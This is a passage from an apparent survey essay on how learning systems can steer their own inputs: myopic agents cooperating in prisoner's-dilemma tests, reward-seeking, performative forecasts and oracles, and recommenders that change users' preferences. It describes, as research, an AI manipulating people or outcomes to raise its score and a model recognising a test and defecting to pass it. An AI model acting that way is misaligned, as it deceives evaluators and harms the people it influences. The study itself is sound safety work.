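| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 onto A1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A2 |
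| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A2 |

The defector does well for one step and is copied to one other place. Both defectors then do worse because they are playing against their own earlier defections, and the outer loop replaces them with cooperators.

Q-learning picks up the same correlation from its own history. It keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each move. If the agent had cooperated last time in half of all cases, whatever it did next, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But an agent that mostly sticks to one move tends to repeat itself. If a fraction m of both kinds of move repeat the one before, the averages become

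$$Q(\text{defect}) = \tfrac{1}{2} - m, \qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = m - 1,$$

and cooperating looks better once m is above 3/4.

The learner also made a random move a tenth of the time, which produces a cycle. During a cooperative stretch, a random defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate becomes the higher one, the agent starts to defect, but from the second defection onwards it earns −1/2 each time, so the estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the failed runs both estimates hovered around −0.07, which means that 7% of the cooperative moves, but 43% of the defections, came straight after the opposite move. Since switches in each direction must be about equally common, the agent must cooperate roughly six times as often as it defects, or 86% of the time, which matches the observed behaviour. The pattern persisted when the researchers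 extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they did not prove that it lasts indefinitely.

A developer who wants a myopic system therefore has to check more than the discount factor, because any procedure that compares whole agents after they have had time to affect their surroundings can reward those effects. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes such procedures in the way companies train and use AI agents today. A training loop may run many instances of one model and carry forward those whose actions earned a reward. After release, a customer may give the next job to the instance that finished the last one. These procedures can work like an outer loop even if nobody intends them as meta-learning, although we can't tell from the unit tests how strong the effect is in systems of that size.

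### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. In the bedside monitor example, a monitor that sounded the alarm would lose its point and move on to another sleeper, and the next monitor would get the easy predictions.

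With swapping, helping a successor under population-based training brings the helper no benefit and also lowers its rank, because the outer loop ranks learners against one another. In the five-agent example, suppose each agent moves along one place after every step. The defector A1 moves to a place where another agent has just cooperated, so A1 receives 1/2 again. The cooperator that takes A1's old place receives −1, and a copy of a defector overwrites it. If A1's first copy again goes to A2, all five agents are defectors after six steps, whereas all five became cooperators without swapping.

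Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the baseline level in both tests, and no Q-learning run with swapping ended in mostly cooperative play. Swapping was less effective for small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method needs more learners than there are steps in an interval, so that no learner is assigned the same copy twice before the outer loop acts. It also needs copies that are alike and do not affect one another. Real users differ and become less alike over time, and swapping did not reduce the shift in the same paper's simulated news recommender. The learners also need to be separate. If a hospital ran one shared model at every bedside, the monitor swapped in beside a newly woken patient would have the same policy as the one that woke the patient. A developer who compared that model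 with a rival by average score across all the beds would still reward it for sounding the alarm.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

So far "pursuing an incentive" has meant only that a learner performs the behaviour, not that it wants a high score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner discusses deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. He argues that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal itself as their main aim. Reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. If a robot receives reward for picking up trash, training builds routines for recognising trash, going to it and putting it away, and none of these has to involve the idea of reward.

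This objection does not undermine the unit tests, because the agent in the prisoner's dilemma has one adjustable number and no room for aims, yet it can still end up cooperating. The objection matters more for predictions about large systems, because training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. A monitor that never sounds the alarm in training never receives the reward for doing so, however large that reward is. Showing that an incentive is present, or that a causal diagram admits one, is then weak evidence that a system will act on it.

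The same argument also suggests that a monitor that has learned in training to wake people may keep waking them after the developer removes the incentive, because it has acquired a habit of sounding the alarm. The developer would have to remove the incentive before training, or train the monitor again.

One reply is that Turner's argument concerns model-free methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without predicting the consequences of its actions. Some agents do plan, such as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, which searches ahead for the moves most likely to win. A monitor that planned this way to maximise its points over an hour, using a good model of sleepers and alarms, could choose the alarm without ever having tried it. It seems fair to call reward the target of such an agent.

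The phrase "optimising for reward" is ambiguous. It can describe the training procedure, which selects policies that score well regardless of what goes on inside them, as population-based training does when it copies the top 20%. It can also describe what the resulting policy aims at, which is the subject of Turner's claim. Training can select for reward without producing a policy that aims at it, so the finished system may often act in ways that raise its score without having that aim. In a new situation, an agent with a trained habit will repeat the habit, whereas an agent that aims at reward will look for whatever raises the score there, including ways of changing the task that were never rewarded in training.

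### Which traits spread in training

The disagreement is easier to address if we treat aiming at reward as one of many traits that training might strengthen, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* does. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which it defines as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions (quoted in Betley 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). Turner's trash-grabbing routine is one example, and a routine that works out what the grader will score highly and then does it would be another. In this model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and its final strength also depends on how likely it was at the start.

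In the prisoner's dilemma, the starting point matters because the REINFORCE update depends on how often the agent already defects. The factor p(1 − p) makes the push towards defecting about 25 times weaker when the agent defects 1% of the time than when it defects half the time, even though the advantage of defecting is the same. A rare behaviour spreads slowly because training has few instances of it to reinforce. The research group Geodesic makes a broader argument of this kind in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics and focuses on what a language model is like before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

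The variety of training tasks also affects whether a learner comes to seek reward. If each of 100 tasks has its own best habit, training strengthens each habit on only one task, but all 100 tasks can strengthen a general routine for finding out what earns points. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, and supports this with a mathematical toy model. In the model, enough extra diversity makes up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between runs that end in reward-seeking and runs that don't is roughly a straight line when diversity and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales.

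Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. They introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework that describes the training pressures behind the change, and test it on several training set-ups and models.

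If more varied training does make reward-seeking more likely in large models, Turner's argument is less reassuring. A system could act on an incentive to change its task in a setting where training had never rewarded it for doing so, because training elsewhere had taught it to look for whatever scores well. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting as a possible countermeasure, which means telling a model during training that some unwanted behaviour is acceptable in the current context, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait. Measurements on real language models are mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported growing reward-seeking in one training run, but vigji (2026),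 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model.

### Running the test on language models

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have already written. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this training "consequence-blind", since the model's outputs don't affect which text comes next in the data. It is like training the bedside monitor on recordings of past nights. The essay adds that training stops being consequence-blind once developers use AI-generated text, because a model's outputs can then end up in later training data.

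Krueger has proposed using the prisoner's dilemma test to check whether a pretrained language model is indifferent to its effects on its future inputs. But the test was built to compare learning methods, and a finished model needs some way to learn what it should maximise. The experimenter could explain the rewards in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. Krueger favours fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning. With a method like REINFORCE, the updates would push towards defection on average, so a model that kept cooperating would be going against the overall pressure of its training. Krueger would consider that fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with the model, and would advise against deploying it until it had been investigated.

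Even with this result, the model may be cooperating only because it imitates the many people in human writing who plan ahead. Moving the game far from anything in the training data, perhaps into an invented language, would make imitation less likely. A model that did care about its future inputs might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data, and defect in order to pass. A more elaborate environment with the same reward structure would be harder to recognise. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a test on a language model.

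## Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only makes forecasts can still change the outcome, because people act on its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative and lists traffic, crime and share-price forecasts as other cases. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the broader claim that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people.

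Predictions that change what they predict are a problem for a long-standing safety proposal, the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle trained to be right can raise its score by giving answers that make the world easier to predict. The forecast itself then causes an auto-induced distributional shift.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of supervised learning with one that depends on the model. They write θ for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on those cases:

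$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A developer can check for stability by testing other models on the existing data, but checking for optimality requires working out what data each of those models would have produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes this as the difference between doing well in hindsight and doing well in a counterfactual comparison.

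Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining, which means finding the best model for the data that arose under the last one. If this process settles down, it settles on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and

$$\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta.$$

Here ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, retraining works if people don't react too strongly to the model.

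When predictions change what they predict, there may be no stable model. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. In the simplest version, any forecast above one half prevents the outbreak and any other forecast lets it happen. A model retrained on the results would alternate between forecasting 0 and 1 forever.

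### An honest forecast with the worst score

In this invented example, a ticket site publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes fans hurry, so the true chance of a sell-out is

$$q = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is p = 0.5. Suppose the site measures its forecasts by squared error, with Y equal to 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is

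$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.2p - 0.2p^2.$$

The term (p − q)² is the forecast's error, and q(1 − q) is the noise that remains even if the forecast is right.

| Forecast p | True chance q | Forecast's error | Noise | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
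| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The honest forecast has the highest loss. A forecast of 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but it also discourages fans and makes the result less uncertain, which subtracts 0.09. A forecast of 1 has the same loss as a forecast of 0 because it fills the hall, which also makes the result less uncertain.

Whether a learner moves towards 0.5 or away from it depends on which part of the slope it follows. The slope of the expected loss is

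$$\frac{dL}{dp} = 2(p-q) + 0.6(1-2p).$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true chance. Ordinary retraining uses only this term, because it fits the forecast to past concerts and treats their outcomes as fixed. The second term comes from the forecast's effect on the fans, and only a search for the optimal model includes it. At p = 0.4, the first term is −0.08 and the second is 0.12, so a search that includes both would lower the forecast and move it further from the true chance.

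Retraining meets the convergence condition here because ε = 0.6 is less than γ/β = 1. A site that starts by forecasting 0 sees 20% of concerts sell out, so it next forecasts 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, converging towards 0.5. Each round brings the forecast closer to the sell-out rate that results from it, but the expected loss rises from 0.200 to 0.232, 0.244 and 0.248.

The ticket site's forecast affects the concert before the site scores the forecast. So, unlike the bedside monitor, the site's learner has an incentive to steer the outcome even with a horizon of one step, and setting the discount factor to zero doesn't hide that incentive.

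Some researchers don't regard the optimal model as a problem. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the distributions they induce. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods that minimise performative risk directly. Minimising that risk makes sense for a firm that cares only about its loss, but in the concert example it means that fans read "0%" when the chance is 20%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if people react weakly enough, but their bound allows a gap of 0.6 there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual gap is 0.5.

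### What a better scoring rule can do

If a forecast can't affect the outcome, a strictly proper scoring rule such as squared error gives a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting what it believes. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast events, with proper scoring rules as a training signal. This is safe as long as nobody acts on a forecast before its outcome is settled. Otherwise the score also reflects any effect the forecast had on the outcome.

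*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether some other scoring rule could restore honesty. The paper counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is out. It proves that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is honest but a different one scores better. It also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world might react to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the scale.

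The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. With two possible outcomes and squared-error scoring, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the strength of that influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the concert example, this limit is 30 percentage points and the actual error is 20. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

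With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, the reward for accuracy varies enormously from one probability to another. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

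In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, but built a simple class of rules that do deter it in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the forecast's error and leaving out the noise in the outcomes. If the ticket site forecasts 0 for 100 similar concerts and 20 of them sell out, the estimated error is 0.2², less a small correction for chance, or about 0.038. An honest forecast of 0.5 would have an expected error of zero, so steering the outcome no longer improves the site's score. The method needs at least two comparable events with the same forecast, because a single outcome isn't enough to separate error from noise. It therefore can't score forecasts of one-time events, which many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle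 are about.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead proposes removing the prediction's influence on the outcome used to score it. Its counterfactual oracle writes an answer, which a random process occasionally hides from everyone. After such an "erasure", an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The oracle gets no reward when people read the answer, so it does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read it, which its wording can't affect.

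They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts it learned from, but stayed high on the forecasts people read. For example, if a company would have made 6 with the forecast hidden, the network forecasts 6, but the company makes 7.8 when investors see the forecast.

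The scoring also has to work without human help and resist tampering. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the system can read the result. Nobody may put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then take the second one's influence into account.

Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read its answers, so it can still make one of them come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking it questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make that outcome likely.

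Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world. Anyone reading the answer knows that its premise, that nobody reads it, is false. If a concert has a 20% chance of selling out when no forecast exists, the oracle predicts 20%, and the chance then rises to 32%. The objection is weaker when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that somebody who asks about future risks wants predictions that keep themselves from coming true, and a forecast of what happens if nobody acts is a good basis for acting. It also describes a version of the oracle in which answers are erased only in the model the system plans with, so no real answers are wasted.

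If the question is instead what will happen once people have read the answer, several answers can be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Savers react to the forecast, and if the AI publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run will match it. Under squared error, the expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so even a forecaster limited to these honest answers would prefer 10% or 90% to 60%. Its choice between 10% and 90% would then determine whether the bank is likely to fail.

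Heitzig proposes removing the oracle's choice by having it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases, this set is the range from the event's probability with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the concert, the range would be 20% to 50%, provided people react to a range much as they would to the numbers in it. This approach gives readers a vaguer answer and requires good estimates of how people would react to every set the oracle might report. Heitzig also acknowledges that such answers are hard to reward with a proper scoring rule.

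### Conditional forecasts and competing predictors

An oracle could also give a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. For Covid, it could forecast many cases without social distancing and few with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome, the correct conditional forecast stays the same whatever the oracle reports. The Covid question then has a correct answer, although it had none before.

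The weakness is that only the forecast for the chosen action is tested. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and can choose plan A, with a 50% chance of success, or plan B, with a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose plan A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster that gives plan A a 20% chance and plan B the correct 25% leads the manager to choose plan B, and its expected squared error is about 0.19. The false forecast about plan A does not increase its error because nobody tries plan A.

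*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) addresses this by making predictors compete. Each of two predictors is scored on its own accuracy minus the other's, and the manager can act on the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan. If one predictor gives plan A a 20% chance and the other correctly gives it 50%, the manager still chooses A. The first predictor's expected error is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so on average the first loses 0.09 points and the second gains 0.09. A predictor gains nothing by steering the manager towards a plan that is easier to predict, because the noise in the outcome affects both predictors equally and cancels out.

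Hudson proves that in equilibrium, where no predictor could do better by changing only its own forecasts, the manager takes the best action and every predictor honestly forecasts its outcome. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so the incentive to forecast honestly is unlikely to arise by accident.

To test the idea, Hudson trained models in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately followed the slope through each forecast's effect on the decision, as in the second term of the concert equation. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the chosen action, but their forecasts across all actions got much worse and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved. Competition also removed manipulation from models that had already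 learned it, and the version using two different forecasts from one model did so faster than cutting out the effect on the decision.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which real predictors don't. Drawing two different forecasts from the same model partly tests this assumption, but only in the simulation. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing between restaurants, and a forecast that lunch will be disappointing could lead the professor to order something cheap. The forecast would then influence the meal even though it was conditional on the restaurant.

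### Models trained on text already written

In the post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Steven Byrnes calls the consequence-blind training of language models on existing text "postdictive learning" and argues that it creates no incentive to manipulate the answers. Byrnes thinks this may be safer than a counterfactual oracle, whose hidden answers might still leak into the world by some unnoticed route.

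Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accept that historical data contain no such incentive, but find this less reassuring. Training on these data doesn't reward a model for considering its own influence, but doesn't penalise it either, because the data include no case in which the model's forecast should have affected the outcome but didn't. What the model does once people act on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises. The data do include text in which people reason about the effects of forecasts, and the model could learn to do the same. If asked for a share price a year ahead, it might expect its users to trade on the answer and forecast a fall that their selling then causes.

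Byrnes disagrees with Hubinger and colleagues mainly about how much the lack of an incentive proves. Byrnes also warns that a learner might still do something that training doesn't encourage. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither comes with an experiment. To steer outcomes, a model would have to notice its influence and compare possible forecasts by how well each would score after people had reacted. Predicting old text gives it no practice at this comparison, but later reinforcement learning on forecasts that people had read would. Byrnes likewise prefers training by backpropagation, which follows only the intended steps of a calculation, to trial and error, which keeps whatever improves the score.

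Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model to predict a world in which nobody looks at its forecasts. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI taking control, and predict what that AI would write. They think it is more promising to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems at all, because other systems could also anticipate the model's forecasts and act on them.

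### Retraining on influenced data

When developers retrain a model on data it has influenced, the outcomes in that data are already fixed, but they partly reflect the model's earlier forecasts. Ordinary retraining still leaves out the second term of the concert equation, so it doesn't reward steering, but it can influence which outcome occurs. If the newspaper's AI starts by forecasting a 50% chance of a bank run and its developers keep retraining it on the results, its forecasts fall to 10%, whereas they rise to 90% if it starts at 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a search for the best score, because the result depends on the starting point and not on anything the system is optimising.

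Byrnes gives an example in which the drift is in one direction. Traders secretly watch a model's expectations about share prices. When it expects a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing. Its forecasts of rises therefore tend to come true, while many of its forecasts of falls don't, and it gradually stops forecasting falls. Telling the model what the traders did would let it learn that their buying pushed prices up.

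A model can also look better than it is when its predictions influence the data used to judge it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect an app's existing users, its potential users or both. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the developer's own data confirm a model that will fail on new people. They prove limits on how much the model's performance can differ between the two groups and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, though they show that retraining on the distorted data can improve the guarantees.

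The incentive to steer returns if developers choose between models by how well they score in deployment. A ticket site would find an average loss of 0.20 for a model forecasting 0 and 0.25 for an honest one, so it would keep the model forecasting 0. Population-based training made myopic learners fail the unit tests through the same kind of selection. Hudson lists such selection as one way steering could arise without anyone training for it directly. Another is that models could search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.

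*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes ruling out both kinds of feedback. The predictor learns only from a fixed dataset and a prior (its starting probabilities), and the results of releasing its forecasts must not affect its training or the choice of its successors. A developer who followed this rule could not choose a forecaster by its track record with real users. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose own hidden goals cause serious harm. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, because causing serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions. Another essential step is separating facts from people's claims in the training data. The paper specifies what this step must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for it.

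## When the system can change what people want

It is harder to judge a system by a person's rating of it than by something anyone can check, such as whether a concert sold out, because the system may change what that person likes. The person may then disagree with their earlier self about whether the system did well, and it isn't obvious which of the two should judge.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically and compares eight ways of choosing whose ratings count. It finds that each one either risks influence people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

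### A decision process with a changing person

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that applies to every step. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a cognitive state θ, which covers whatever in the person affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the outside world, s, and the person:

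$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so two versions of the same person can rate the same step differently. The model does not specify which version's rating to use, so the designer has to choose.

A designer cannot avoid this choice by treating θ as part of the world and writing a single reward function that depends on it. That function still has to give one number to a step that two versions of the person rate differently. If it uses the person's rating at the time of the step, the designer has already made the choice.

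Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover one true set of preferences behind the changing ones, because this would take either a complete account of human bias or a person who had none. They therefore define R_θ as whatever the best available method would learn from the person in state θ, biases included.

People also change without any help from AI, so the model needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. Write ξ^θ for the sequence of cognitive states a person goes through. A policy π influences the person if

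$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. There is an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person.

Like Carey's impact incentive, this definition includes side effects, which a control incentive leaves out. It applies whether or not the change is good, so a successful teacher influences pupils in this sense.

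The baseline can be hard to define in practice. A news feed has to show something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, Bob goes back to his original views. His ratings depend on which version of him we ask:

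| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the score is the sum of Bob's ratings, with each step rated by Bob as he is at that moment. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 the first time, because the original Bob rates that step, and +100 each time after that. Converting him pays when

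$$-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H, \quad \text{that is, when } H > 2.2.$$

| Steps counted (H) | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob. The bedside monitor made the same kind of trade when it gave up one point to wake the sleeper. But the monitor then earned its points through correct predictions, while this system earns them through the approval of someone it has changed.

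Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to using this score, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

The original Bob couldn't reliably prevent his conversion by rating it worse, though a defender of the score might say he should have done so if it were really that bad. Over ten steps, he would have to rate the first push below −800 to prevent it. The conspiracy theorist he would become could then raise his own ratings, and the two could keep trying to outweigh each other forever. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

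Adding up ratings also assumes that a point from one version of a person is worth the same as a point from another. In a second example, someone rates being left alone at 5 and being pushed at 0. Pushing changes their state of mind, and they then rate being left alone at 25 and being pushed at 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Yet over ten steps, a system that leaves them alone scores 50, while one that pushes them for nine steps and then stops scores 185.

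Someone who thinks the second state of mind is a happier one may accept this result. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference that every version of the person shares.

### Fixing the person's first answer

A developer could instead learn the person's preferences at the start and use them to rate everything that follows. The system then can't raise its score by changing what the person wants. This protects the original Bob, who would rate three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of being left alone at +30.

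But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his original views and no longer wanted to see the theories, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought.

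Using the first answer can also move people away from the preferences they started with. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10.

An assistant scored on Derek's first answer will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. It gains nothing from changing his tastes, which change only because he got what he asked for. There is also no limit to how unhappy he could become, because his later ratings never enter the score. The best policy would be the same if he rated life as a poet at −1,000 a step instead of −10.

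Derek's case is less clear than Bob's because some people think an ambition can be worth its cost in happiness. But it still shows that ignoring changes in preferences is different from preventing them.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others:

| Objective | What it maximises | Best argument for it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
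| Real-time reward | Ratings of each step by the person at that moment | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It pays to turn people into more generous raters, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Ratings of every step by the person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier views count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Ratings of every step by the person at the start | The system can't change ratings that are already fixed | It can lock views in, or make someone miserable, as with Derek |
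| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the versions the person would have become without the system | People can still grow, and views the system caused don't count | It can't help people develop better than they would have alone, and it still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, using only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | Often only inaction meets the condition |
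| Myopic reward | The present step's rating | The system gains nothing from better ratings later | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system may be less capable |
| Privileged reward | Ratings of every step by one chosen version of the person | It works if the designer picks the right version | Somebody has to pick, and satisfying that version can still change the person, as with Derek |
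| ParetoUD | No single total: it looks for a policy that every version rates at least as highly as inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without costing another | No version of the person is worse off because the system exists | One objection can rule out everything except inaction |

Real-time reward converts Bob but leaves Derek alone. Initial, natural shifts and myopic reward influence Derek but leave Bob alone, as long as Bob starts with his original views. Final reward influences both men. With privileged reward, the result depends on which version the designer picks. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD influence neither man, and in these two examples they do so by never acting.

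Final reward matters in practice because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, has people compare finished responses. They judge each response after it has affected them, so a response can do well by winning them over. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a woman called Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat more healthily. If training rewards only her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may learn that calming her worries about fast food works better than changing her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

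Matching real training methods to these objectives requires simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes. If it can't, the learned reward will probably mix the views of many people at many times, and according to the paper, there is no reason to expect that mixture to strike the right balance.

### When versions of a person disagree

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version of the person that could arise. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy according to the original Bob is never to show him conspiracy theories, while the best policy according to the conspiracy theorist he could become is always to show them.

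Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there, which she rates at +10, or nudge her to exercise, which she rates at −100. Exercise gives her energy, and she then rates further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. But any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way, so if a system met both Bob and Diana, the rule would be wrong about one of them.

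The natural objection is that the model omits important facts, such as that exercise is good for Diana and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could supply every morally relevant fact for a general-purpose system, which will encounter many situations nobody planned for. Their argument shows that ratings alone don't settle the matter, but leaves open whether ratings combined with other evidence could.

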